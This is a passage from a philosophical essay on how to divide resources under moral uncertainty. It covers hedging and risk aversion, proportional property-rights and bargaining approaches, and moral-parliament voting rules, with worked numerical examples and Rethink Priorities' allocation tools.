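Greaves and colleagues do not call the desire to make a difference immoral. A donor may want her life to be meaningful, and they claim only that this motive differs from benevolence. It seems a poor motive for deciding how humanity should use other star systems. But their objection does not apply to aversion to risk in total value, and they say explicitly that risk aversion in general need not favour options that are plainly worse for the world. If a civilisation controls all the resources and would otherwise achieve nothing on either view, the difference it makes equals the total value.

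### Mixing projects that might do harm

Michael St Jules makes a case for mixed portfolios that doesn't depend on variance. In *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, he considers donors who can't settle on one set of probabilities, or on how to weigh humans against other animals. A health charity helps people but might increase meat consumption. A charity for farmed animals might have bad effects on wild ones. Each project alone could plausibly do more harm than good, but a combination might be good for every group. St Jules assumes constant returns, so his argument doesn't rely on diminishing returns.

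Suppose a unit spent on health does at least 5 units of good for people, but might do up to 3 units of harm to farmed animals and up to 3 to wild animals. A unit spent on farmed animals does them at least 1 unit of good, but might do up to 2 units of harm to wild animals. A unit spent on wild animals does them at least 3 units of good and affects nobody else. Spending 1 unit on health, 4 on farmed animals and 5 on wild animals, the proportions St Jules uses, then does at least 5 net units of good for people, 1 for farmed animals and 4 for wild animals. No single project could guarantee gains for all three groups.

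St Jules thinks it is irrational to choose a portfolio that is worse than some alternative on one plausible view and no better on the rest. He also favours portfolios that are better than doing nothing on every plausible view, but calls this more of a personal preference.

A commenter objects that the mixture is unnecessary if the gains to the three groups can be added on one scale. A mixture can have a positive worst-case total only if at least one of its projects does, so donors could put everything into that project, which in the example is the wild-animal charity. St Jules accepts this for risk-neutral donors when the gains can be added and the projects' effects are independent. He thinks hedging still has a role when there is no common scale, as when donors don't know how to weigh one species against another. It can also help when effects are linked. For example, if two projects each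 have effects ranging from −1 to 2, but one does well exactly when the other does badly, their combined effect is always 1.

St Jules's argument is therefore strongest where the views are hardest to compare, but it barely narrows the choice of how to divide the 100 units. He prefers portfolios that are good on every view, which excludes giving everything to A because, on view B, that is no better than doing nothing. His preference still allows any division that gives both views something, including 99 units for A and one for B.

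He also asks whether donors should judge their own portfolios or their whole community's. If they judge the community's, many should move to whichever cause the others are most likely to be harming. St Jules doubts there is any fundamental reason to stop at a community, since its boundaries are fairly arbitrary. Extending the judgment beyond the community leads back to the world's total. He acknowledges that his special treatment of doing nothing resembles the difference-making preference that Greaves and colleagues criticise.

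### Does rationality require or forbid it?

Tarsney calls his position a moderate defence of hedging, by which he means any method that weighs theories by their probability and by the strength of the reasons they provide. He argues that being rational means responding coherently to one's reasons as one understands them. Someone who thinks that a moral theory might be true, and that it would give her strong reasons, can't coherently ignore those reasons. Tarsney concludes that people are at least sometimes rationally required to hedge. This doesn't automatically support splitting, because comparing the averages and then giving all 100 units to A would also count as hedging.

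Tarsney doubts that rationality requires neutrality about risk. One weaker requirement he considers is to reject any option that another stochastically dominates. An option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Giving A 40 units and B 60 offers a 0.4 chance of 60 and a 0.6 chance of 40. It is dominated by giving A 60 and B 40, which reverses those chances. By the same reasoning, the decision-maker should never give A less than half. But no division between 50–50 and 100–0 dominates any other, so this requirement allows her to choose whichever suits her attitude to risk, including a 60–40 split or full commitment to A.

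Tarsney also suggests that a stronger rule might apply when theories agree about risk. If A and B both implied that people should maximise expected value when unsure of the facts, she would also average across the two theories, and so back A. This raises the question of what she should do if the theories disagree about risk.

Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) uses a counterexample to argue against maximising expected moral value and against a wider family of rules for moral uncertainty. Tarsney gives a similar case, partly inspired by Nissan-Rozen's, to show how disagreement about risk causes trouble. George can have 100 units of lifetime wellbeing for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 2,500. He has a credence of 0.3 in a risk-neutral theory, on which the gamble is worth 250 and the sure thing 100. He has a credence of 0.7 in a risk-averse theory that averages the square roots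 of the payoffs, on which the gamble scores 5 and the sure thing 10.

To put these scores on one scale, Tarsney stipulates that the theories agree about the value of a guaranteed 100, so the risk-averse theory now puts the gamble at 50 and the sure thing at 100. Averaging across the theories gives the gamble 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 50 = 110, so George should take it. But if he takes square roots again when he combines the theories, the gamble scores 9.69 and the sure thing 10, so he should refuse. George doesn't know whether to be risk-averse, but he seems to need the answer before he can deal with that uncertainty.

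Nissan-Rozen blames the problem on the assumption that comparisons between theories are meaningful. George's case doesn't support this, because the problem remains even though Tarsney stipulates how the theories compare. The problem also arises only if George's credence in the risk-neutral theory is between 0.25 and about 0.34, where the two ways of combining the theories disagree. Outside that range, he can act without deciding how to treat moral risk. If Nissan-Rozen is nevertheless right that comparisons are meaningless, this is a bigger problem for the risk-averse case for splitting than for plain averaging, because the risk-averse case requires comparing levels as well as units between theories.

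Dietrich and Jabarian give an example that is a stronger objection to averaging, because the theories in it agree about risk. Someone has equal credence in two views, and on both of them a coin toss between a value of 4 and a value of 0 is worth 1, less than its expected value of 2. Her first option has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one view and 0 on the other. Her second is a coin toss between an outcome worth 4 on both views and one worth 0 on both. Either way she has an even chance of ending up with 4 or 0, yet the usual average scores the first option at 2 and the second at 1. She is certain that risk aversion is correct, but the usual method still makes her neutral about moral risk.

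The alternative is to evaluate the whole gamble by each view's standards, including the risk that the view itself is wrong, and then average the results. Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) conditionally defended this approach in an earlier version of the paper, arguing that it respects what people believe about risk. It gives A 60 of the 100 units if both views have the logarithmic attitude, about 72 if only B does, and all 100 if both are neutral.

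Much then depends on how the values were measured. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that the averaging methods in their family all agree in every case only if the decision-maker is certain that a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale for the value of futures guarantees this, because they defined it using gambles. If A and B are linear on that scale, every method in the family gives all 100 units to A. A view on which it is wrong to gamble with happy lives wouldn't be linear on that scale, because the caution would already appear as diminishing returns.

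## The case for giving each moral view its own share of resources

Some philosophers would split the 100 units without treating the choice as a gamble. They think each moral view should control resources in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, so A should control 60 units and B 40.

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes J, an investment banker who plans to give away most of what she earns. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best recipients, and 0.4 in a theory on which it is far better to protect future generations from climate change. The theories agree about everything else in her life. Lloyd thinks it plausible that she should give 60 per cent of the money to health and 40 per cent to climate. Kaczmarek and colleagues have the same intuition about Jane, who was choosing between deworming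 pills and soup kitchens. They find the split attractive in her case because neither charity helps or hinders the other, and because the stakes of the gift are high on both theories compared with those of the other decisions she will face.

Lloyd considers whether the intuition about J is just a bad habit. Investors offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four share funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into shares. This is a poor way to invest, and J might be making the same mistake. Lloyd replies that the intuition about J survives reflection much better than intuitions about splitting investments do. Readers who don't find this to be true of their own intuitions will need an argument.

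### Compromise instead of insurance

Kaczmarek and colleagues think that a rule for moral uncertainty should select the best compromise between moral theories, rather than the best gamble on which of them is true. They don't defend splitting resources as a way to reduce risk. People with different preferences can compromise without measuring their satisfaction on a common scale, so a decision-maker who compromises between two theories doesn't have to compare units or levels of value across them.

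Lloyd also questions the analogy with ordinary gambling. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect good and bad luck to even out, which is one reason to maximise the average. But a theory that is wrong about one donation is wrong about every donation of the same type, so repetition doesn't help. The analogy also leads to a regress, as George's case suggested: someone who is unsure how cautious to be about the facts must also be unsure how cautious to be about morality, and about that uncertainty too. Lloyd avoids this by giving moral uncertainty its own rule. These points weaken the case for averaging, but they aren't reasons to prefer shares in proportion to credence over other compromises.

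### Moral views as property owners

Lloyd's property rights theory assigns each moral theory an imaginary agent who is certain that the moral theory is true. Each agent owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that agent's theory, and can spend it on anything the decision-maker could. The agents can also trade and make contracts. The decision-maker should then carry out the agents' combined choices.

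The model is a market because moral uncertainty is partly a problem of scarcity. A surgeon with an unlimited supply of organs would have no reason to consider killing one patient to save five, whichever moral theory is true. In a market, people deal with scarcity by starting with some property and exchanging it, and under ideal conditions they trade only when both sides gain.

J's agents have nothing to exchange, so she splits her donations sixty–forty. Another of Lloyd's characters, Kathleen, has to choose a career as well as a charity. One of her theories implies that the world needs more climate researchers like her, and the other that it needs more donations to global health. The climate agent can give the health agent money in exchange for working hours. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence alone would suggest, and donates only to global health.

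Agents can also lend to each other. Suppose a decision-maker has equal credence in two theories and has 100 units to spend now and another 100 later. The best project on the first theory is available only now, and the best on the second is available only later. On each theory, its own best project is worth 10 per unit, the other theory's is worth 1, and a third project, which is always available, is worth 2. If each agent spends its own 50 units in each period, the total is worth 750 on either theory. If the second agent lends its 50 units now and gets 50 back later, each theory's best project receives 100 units and the total is worth 1,100 on either theory.

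When several deals would benefit both sides, Lloyd tentatively picks the one that leaves the less satisfied agent as high as possible in its own ranking of the acceptable deals. When there are two agents and the possible deals lie on a single line between them, this deal is the midpoint of the line.

### Stakes within and between theories

With lending, each theory can have the most influence over the decisions that matter most according to that theory. But the model does not compare how much a decision matters across theories. Suppose the decision-maker replaces view B with a version on which everything matters a hundred times as much. Averaging would move all 100 units to B, while Lloyd's theory would leave B with 40.

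Lloyd prefers to reply that comparisons of this kind are impossible, even in cases that look easy. For example, two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts animals and one that doesn't, seem to agree about the value of saving a human life. Lloyd disputes this because only the first version ever permits treating a human badly to benefit animals, so one could equally say that human welfare matters less on that version. This isn't very convincing, since two people can agree about what a life is worth and disagree about what else has value. If even rough comparisons are sometimes possible, Lloyd's theory discards useful information.

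In return, the decision-maker gets protection from fanaticism. The view with a credence of 0.001 and enormous stakes, which received all 100 units under plain averaging, now receives a tenth of a unit. Its agent can get more only by offering the other agents something in exchange.

### When credences change

Lloyd doesn't think that old contracts should bind someone who has changed her mind. Under the theory, each decision depends on what the agents would have agreed to if the decision-maker had always had her present credences and evidence. Suppose her credence in the second agent's theory falls from 0.5 to 0.2 before that agent gets its loan back. The agent's favourite project would then receive about 66 of the later 100 units, instead of all of them.

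This flexibility makes some useful contracts worthless. In one of Lloyd's examples, a second 100 units has a 20 per cent chance of arriving, and the first theory implies that the other agent would do great damage with its half of them. The first agent gives up its original 50 units in return for about 25 of the other's new 50 if the windfall comes. If it does come, Lloyd recalculates the contract as if both agents had known from the start that it would, and the payout shrinks to about 5. Lloyd argues that a theory shouldn't benefit from the decision-maker's earlier ignorance. But a contract works as insurance only if it still holds after the outcome is known.

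The recalculation can also cancel a deal that is better on both theories. If a decision-maker is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of two linear views from 0.5 to 0.6, committing everything to whichever view gains credence is the better plan on both, so the agents would agree to it in advance. After she reads the argument, Lloyd's rule splits the units sixty–forty despite the agreement.

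Changing credences also raise the question of whether the agents would support moral inquiry. In *Wheeling and dealing*, an informal account of bargaining between moral theories, Plant (2022) imagines a philanthropist with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 who suspects that further study would leave her at 50–50. The agent who would lose influence would oppose the study. (If she expects to end up at 50–50, though, she should arguably move there now.) Lloyd points out that each agent is certain its own theory is true, and so expects an infallible oracle to endorse it. With the 100 units, A's agent would accept a fee of up to 40 for consulting the oracle and B's agent up to 60, because each expects to control everything left. Both would therefore support consulting it for any fee below 40 units, which is also the most that someone who averages A and B should pay.

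### Bargaining without property

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also imagine representatives for moral theories, but theirs own no resources and bargain over the whole decision. The decision-maker's credences determine how much weight each representative has.

Each theory first needs a utility scale based on gambles, like Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale for the value of futures. The theories' scales don't have to be comparable, but every theory must rank gambles by their average utility. This excludes theories with the rank-dependent attitude to risk Buchak defends, which Lloyd considers a serious disadvantage. The property rights theory avoids this problem by using only each agent's ranking of the deals.

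The bargain also needs a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. In a real negotiation this is a matter of fact, but nothing happens when imaginary representatives fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the bargaining theory as a whole work best. It could be the worst available outcome according to each moral theory, the result of doing nothing, or a lottery in which each moral theory's chance of dictating the decision equals the credence in it.

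The Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, then selects the option with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version in which the credences are exponents:

(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)<sup>0.6</sup> × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>0.4</sup>

Here *u* is an option's utility on each view and *d* is the utility of the disagreement point. If all of B's utilities were multiplied by a hundred, every product would grow by the same factor, so the same option would win.

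For two linear views with a disagreement point of zero, the Nash solution splits the resources sixty–forty. This is equivalent to the logarithmic rule from the previous section, since the logarithm of the product that the Nash solution maximizes is 0.6 times the logarithm of A's gain plus 0.4 times the logarithm of B's. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that their approach therefore amounts to a kind of aversion to moral risk. The logarithmic rule needed a common zero for the two views, and here the disagreement point provides it.

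### How the disagreement point changes the result

Suppose A is cautious about gambles and assigns *s* units a utility of √*s*, while B is still linear. If they can't agree, a lottery gives A all 100 units with probability 0.6 and B all 100 with probability 0.4. The lottery is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on view A, the same as 36 units for certain, and 0.4 × 100 = 40 on view B. Any deal that gives A between 36 and 60 units and B the rest is therefore at least as good as the lottery on both views.

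If A gets 50 units, its gain is 7.07 − 6 = 1.07 and B's is 50 − 40 = 10. The weighted product is 1.07<sup>0.6</sup> × 10<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 2.62. It falls to 2.40 if A gets 45 units and to 2.35 if A gets 55, and the best deal is almost exactly an even split. Other disagreement points lead to different deals:

| If there is no agreement | Utility on A | Utility on B | Units A gets in the deal |
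|---|---|---|---|
| Both views get their worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| A lottery decides, weighted by credence | 6 | 40 | 50 |
| Each view spends its own share | 7.7 | 40 | 60 |
| An existing plan gives A everything | 10 | 0 | 100 |

The credences are the same in every row. Lloyd objects that when the fallback is a lottery, a cautious theory loses resources merely because its representative will give some up to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

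The choice of disagreement point can even bring back fanaticism. Suppose that A and B are both linear, that A has a credence of 0.99 and B 0.01, and that failing to agree would be as bad as losing 10,000 units on view A but no loss on view B. The Nash solution now gives B all 100 units, because A's representative has so much more to lose without a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that their approach isn't completely immune to fanaticism, though they find it more resistant than averaging.

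### Making the proportional split the fallback

Kaczmarek and colleagues combine Lloyd's property rights with Nash's solution in their Moral Marketplace Theory. If the representatives can't agree, each spends a share of the resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in its theory. They do otherwise only if there is a deal both prefer. Two rival linear views have no such deal, since every unit one gains the other loses, so the resources stay split sixty–forty.

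Proportional shares are thus an assumption about who owns what, and the bargaining doesn't independently support them. The assumption does help with one of Greaves's objections, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, to using bargaining to justify splitting. With linear views, her model ranks dividing the money sixty–forty equally with holding a sixty–forty lottery for all of it, but people who want to split their donations usually don't want a lottery instead. In the marketplace, neither representative gains by switching to the lottery, so the decision-maker divides the money. Greaves also objects that people feel the same pull towards splitting when they are unsure of the facts, which neither model explains.

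It is harder to explain why a theory should own anything. If two people have put money into a fund, ignoring one of them is unfair to that person, but nobody is wronged when a false theory gets less than its share. The comparison with a market explains how proportional division could work, but someone who cares only about doing as much good as possible can still ask why she should adopt it.

### Counting theories

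Proportional shares avoid the counting problem that My Favourite Theory faced, because two versions of A, each with a credence of 0.3, together get 60 units.

Dividing the gains from a deal is less straightforward. Suppose cooperation between A and B frees 30 extra units that could go to either view. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the original Nash solution, which doesn't use credences as exponents, so each view gets 15. If the decision-maker counts A as two identical theories, A gets 20 because its gain enters the product twice. With Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's exponents, A gets 18 either way, because two exponents of 0.3 have the same effect as one of 0.6. Exact copies don't affect Lloyd's rule either, since it depends only on the least satisfied agent. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the difference between the two Nash solutions unimportant for their purposes, but the version with exponents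 seems safer for anyone unsure how to count theories.

### When priorities agree, clash or have nothing to do with each other

The scope for bargaining depends on how the theories' priorities are related. Plant begins with two theories that have the same priority. If both favour the same charity, it gets all the money.

When their priorities conflict, the representatives can gain by cooperating. In one of Plant's cases, one representative wants to save lives and the other wants to reduce the population, so their efforts would cancel out. Both consider reducing poverty nearly as good as their own first choice, so if their theories have equal credence, they fund that instead. Plant adds that a representative with £1,000 might refuse to compromise with one who has £1, since the first could lose £1 worth of work and still have £999 worth left.

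That is a reason to refuse a complete compromise, but a partial one would still help both. Each could put £1 into reducing poverty, leaving £999 for saving lives. The same is true of Jane's choice between fertility and contraception programmes. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that spending everything on either programme is worth 10 on the theory that favours it and −10 on the other, and that spending everything on bed nets is worth 3 on both. If her credence in the theory that favours more births were 0.8, an 80–20 split between the two programmes would be worth 6 on that theory and −6 on the other. Spending 60 per cent on fertility and 40 per cent on bed nets would be worth 7.2 and −4.8, which is better on both theories. The starting shares still matter, because they determine how much damage each representative can threaten to do.

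Plant illustrates unrelated priorities with a donor who is unsure between two moral views. She has 0.6 credence in total utilitarianism, under which she should reduce the risk of human extinction, and 0.4 in a view under which she should help people in poverty. Neither project affects the other, so she splits her money 60–40 between them, even though, on the utilitarian view, her donations to reduce poverty do hundreds of times less good than they could.

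Proportional division takes little account of what other people are funding. When other donors already favoured A heavily, the decision-maker gave all 100 of her units to B under the logarithmic rule, but with proportional shares she still gives A 60. Lloyd was not sure how to answer a reader who raised a similar objection. The market model does respond to other people's funding if returns diminish within a theory. J's health theory ranks climate charities second, so its agent would give to climate as well if other donors had already met every health need. But if A is linear, its agent will keep funding A however much others have given.

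### Indivisible choices

Some decisions involve no resources to split between moral views. Plant describes a diner who slightly prefers meat to salad, and who has 0.4 credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 0.6 that it is permissible. Mixing meat and salad on one plate is still seriously wrong on the first view and barely better than salad on the second. A lottery and letting the more likely view win both ignore the difference in stakes. Plant prefers a trade over time, in which the diner orders the salad and later does more charity work than she otherwise would have. This works only if the representatives of the two views expect to face further decisions together.

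Lloyd gives each agent lottery tickets in proportion to credence, and lets the agents make contracts before the draw. If a resource comes in many indivisible pieces, each piece has its own lottery. With 100 pieces, A would usually receive between 50 and 70, and its share would get closer to 60 per cent as the number of pieces grew.

Kaczmarek and colleagues show how contracts can make a lottery unnecessary. Ten giraffes are in one flooding mine shaft and 20 canaries are in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals inside but drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. The decision-maker is evenly divided between a view on which all these animals count equally and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Tossing a coin to choose a shaft has an expected value of 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither has a value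 of 18 on the first and 9 on the second, so the two views' representatives agree to it before the toss.

The result can depend on which decisions the representatives consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in utilitarianism, which gives far more weight to the donation, and common-sense morality, which gives far more weight to not killing. If the representatives negotiate both decisions at once, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, so each side gets what it cares about most. If they negotiate the decisions separately, neither has anything to trade, and Jenny tosses a coin each time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any way of grouping decisions is arbitrary, short of planning a whole life at once.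 Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny's options are the plans she can decide on now, which include plans covering both decisions. It is less clear what a civilisation can decide at one time.

Sometimes no contract is possible. Suppose you have 0.1 credence that you should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 0.9 that you must not. Under Lloyd's lottery, you would push him one time in ten. Of the three people who proposed the marketplace theory, one finds that plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They propose instead taking whichever action would have been most likely to win the lottery. You would then never push him, but if two views with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 disagreed over something indivisible, the less likely view would get nothing unless its representative could offer something in exchange.

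## The case for a moral parliament

Some decisions can't be split between moral views. For example, a law that applies everywhere either lets people settle other star systems or forbids it. In a moral parliament, imagined delegates vote on one outcome for everyone, and they can concede one issue to get what they want on another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In 2009 Bostrom published a brief, informal version, with the example of someone who has 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly serve her own interests, but it might have her donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other issues to get this. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021)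 gives the first formal account.

### How the parliament decides

The decision-maker lists the moral views she finds plausible and gives each one delegates in proportion to her credence in it. If she has 60% credence in view A and 40% in view B, then A gets 60 of 100 seats and B gets 40. The delegates then negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Finally, each delegate casts one vote on each motion.

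Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is ordering dinner and has credence in four views:

| View | Credence | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only humans matter | 40% | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs matter too, but clams don't | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| Animal Welfare: all animals matter | 10% | Lentil curry |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

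Under My Favourite Theory, Kira orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, even though she has only 30 per cent credence that it is permissible, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

That outcome seems to require bargaining over more than one dinner. Curry is the worst of the three dishes for Kira's own welfare, so the Human Welfare delegates rank it last and would agree to it only in return for something else, such as votes on another decision.

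### Proportional chances voting

If the majority always wins, a bloc of 51 delegates in a parliament of 100 can ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord therefore prefer proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. An option with 60 of the 100 votes has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Even a small minority then has something to bargain with, because every vote it moves changes the options' chances.

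Suppose the parliament has to decide whether to allow the settlement of other star systems and whether to allow the design of new kinds of minds. The delegates for views A and B disagree about both. Getting their way on settlement is worth 9 to A's delegates and 1 to B's, and these values are reversed for new minds.

| Procedure | Value on A | Value on B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, no trade | 10 | 0 |
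| Proportional chances, no trade (expected value) | 6 | 4 |
| Each side wins its main issue | 9 | 9 |

Without a deal, A's side has a 60 per cent chance of winning each vote, so it expects 0.6 × (9 + 1) = 6. B's side expects 0.4 × (1 + 9) = 4. If all the delegates vote A's way on settlement and B's way on new minds, each side gets 9 for certain. Under majority rule, A's delegates would refuse this deal because they could win both votes and get 10.

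Both sides would also accept deals that are less even. A's delegates could demand victory on settlement plus up to a five-in-nine chance of winning on new minds, and B's delegates would still expect at least the 4 they would get without an agreement. Newberry and Ord don't specify which deal the delegates would reach, so a complete version of the parliament also needs a theory of bargaining, such as the Nash solution.

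If A and B controlled separate budgets, neither question would have an answer. Lloyd's agents could make the same swap by trading lottery tickets before the draw, so the swap doesn't require a parliament. The two procedures differ when the delegates can't agree, because Lloyd would then hold the lottery and Newberry and Ord wouldn't. In their parliament, as in Bostrom's version, the delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will follow, but the option with the most votes wins. This keeps the decision-maker from acting on an option that almost every delegate opposed. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real politicians would eventually notice the deception, but they can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do.

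The drawback is that a moral parliament protects a minority only if the minority can make a deal. If A's and B's delegates find nothing to trade, A's side wins both votes, as it would under majority rule.

The same thing can happen to the 100 units of resources. As Greaves's objection showed, linear views don't favour a sixty–forty division over a sixty–forty lottery, so the delegates have no reason to agree on the division. If each side votes for its own purposes, A gets all 100 units. But if both views imply even a slight aversion to gambling, a division close to sixty–forty is better for both sides, so they have a reason to agree on it. A tiny change in the risk aversion these views imply can therefore move about 40 units.

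### Compromises that averaging misses

Newberry and Ord argue that averaging across views tends to favour extreme options. Suppose one option is worth 10 on view A and 1 on view B, another is worth 1 on A and 10 on B, and a compromise is worth 6 on both. If the two scales are comparable and the credence in A is 0.6, the first option's average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, so it beats the compromise. The compromise has the highest average only if the credence in A is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

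A parliament can select the compromise more often. If all the delegates vote for their favourite, A's side expects 6.4 from the lottery and B's side expects 4.6. Both sides do better if they agree that 80 delegates will vote for the compromise and 20 for A's favourite. A's side then expects 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8, and B's expects 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. The compromise then wins because it has the most votes.

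Newberry and Ord suggest that some kinds of parliament could choose a compromise that would lose under every weighting of the two views, such as one worth 5 on each. But delegates who judge lotteries by their average value wouldn't vote for it. Each extreme option's two scores add up to 11, while the compromise's add up to 10, so any deal that gave the compromise a chance of winning would leave at least one side expecting less than it would without a deal.

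### How much depends on the voting rule

In July 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities announced a tool for dividing a charitable budget using a moral parliament (Shiller, 2024, *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool*). Users choose which worldviews to represent and how many delegates each one gets. A worldview is a set of numbers for how much different things matter, including humans and other animals, present and future people, pleasure and justice, and avoiding risk. Each of the 19 hypothetical projects has a matching profile and a scale, which is the value the project would create if it succeeded and everything it did counted in full. The tool combines these numbers into a score for each project on each worldview, then turns the scores into a budget using a method the user chooses.

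To see how much the method matters, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey, about two thirds of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so utilitarians of various kinds got two thirds of the seats. The same parliament considered the same nine projects under each method:

| Method | Where the money went |
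|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and risks from AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A wide spread, with little for standard global health projects |
| Separate shares, with or without bargaining | The widest spread |

Ranked-choice voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes to the delegates' next choices. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains that in the tool's version of approval voting, a delegate approves every budget that achieves at least 80 per cent of what her ideal budget would. Approval voting favours budgets that offer something to many worldviews, but it can also reward bland ones, because a budget that half the delegates consider acceptable beats one that 45 per cent consider by far the best.

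Some of the spreading of funds comes from the tool's default assumption that value grows with the square root of funding, which favours splitting money between projects even under a single worldview. The results also depend on facts about the projects. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the scale of an existential-threat awareness project by ten, both expected choiceworthiness and bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still didn't.

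Bargaining made little difference to the budgets, because the delegates rarely found a deal. Two delegates who can each fund their own favourite project will usually compromise on a third only if both think it more than half as good as their favourite. Rethink Priorities expects few projects to offer such a compromise between people who care most about animals, those who care most about people alive today and those who care most about future generations. But the tool can't model deals in which delegates concede something now for something later, so it isn't a good test of vote trading across decisions.

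The methods gave more similar results in a bioethics parliament that Clatterbuck (2025) describes in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*. Six worldviews had equal representation in decisions about funding projects against infectious disease. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gave slightly more than half the money to vaccine projects, while a worst-case rule moved money towards antiviral drugs, which two worldviews strongly favoured. Two voting methods that had to pick a single project both chose vaccine outreach. The results may have differed less because Clatterbuck assumed that all the projects were similar in scale, so no worldview could dominate the average with enormous stakes.

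In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which draws on this work to allocate donations. The fund had distributed more than $700,000 by the end of its first round, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*. A worked example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the choice of method can change an allocation. A donor with $10 million has 80 per cent credence in a worldview that discounts the most optimistic estimates of a project's effects, and 20 per cent in one that takes them at face value. If each worldview controls a share of the money proportional to its credence, $8 million goes to global health and $2 million to preventing biological catastrophes. Under expected choiceworthiness, all $10 million goes to preventing biological catastrophes, because that option scores about 10<sup>31</sup> under the less likely worldview,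 while the best score under the other is only about 20,000.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the fund calculates a budget under each of six methods, down from nine at launch, and averages the budgets, weighted by the fund's credence in each method. This limits the damage if one method is badly wrong. But someone still has to choose the credences, and Rethink Priorities considers the evidence for using any particular method weak.

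### Who sets the agenda

Suppose three views have equal credence. The first ranks three options in the order X, Y, Z, the second ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two thirds of the delegates prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. If the parliament votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

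Newberry and Ord call such circular preferences a major theoretical defect, but one that may be almost unavoidable for any method that resists fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty about the facts is too reckless, too timid or liable to circular preferences.

As in Jenny's case, the outcome also depends on which decisions the delegates consider together. If they vote on settlement in one session and new minds in another, with no deals between sessions, A's side wins both. A single session covering every decision a person will ever face would allow the most deals, but nobody could work out what the delegates would agree to. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options are fairly clear. This is reasonable advice for an individual, but in a society, rival camps would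 have strong reasons to disagree about what belongs on the agenda.

Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the winner. MacAskill has defended Borda voting, in which an option gains a point for each alternative a delegate ranks below it and loses a point for each one ranked above it. Suppose A's 60 delegates want to settle a region of space and B's 40 want to preserve it. Settlement wins by 20 points to −20. Then someone proposes a second, slightly worse preservation plan, which everyone ranks just below the first. The original preservation plan now gets 80 points and settlement only 40, so preservation wins, although no delegate has changed how they rank those two options.

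Every voting rule has some fault. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies voting between moral theories to machine learning, explains that a system without a lottery usually has one of two faults. Either it sometimes chooses an option when every voter prefers another, or an irrelevant third option can affect its choice between two others. A genuine proportional lottery avoids the preservation problem, since B's 40 votes have a 40 per cent chance of winning however B's delegates divide them between the two plans. Newberry and Ord lose this advantage by letting the option with the most votes win.

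### Counting one view as several

A parliament seems to avoid the counting problem that My Favourite Theory faces. Newberry and Ord point out that it makes no difference whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or ten versions of it have nine each, provided all the versions favour the same option.

A problem arises when delegates for the same theory favour slightly different options. Suppose theory A has two versions with 30 seats each. Each version assigns 10 to its own favourite option, 9 to the other version's favourite and 0 to B's. If everyone votes for their own favourite, the delegates for each version of A expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.7 from the lottery. If they all voted for one of their two options, one group would expect 6 and the other 5.4. Uniting therefore gives them no gain on average and leaves one group worse off.

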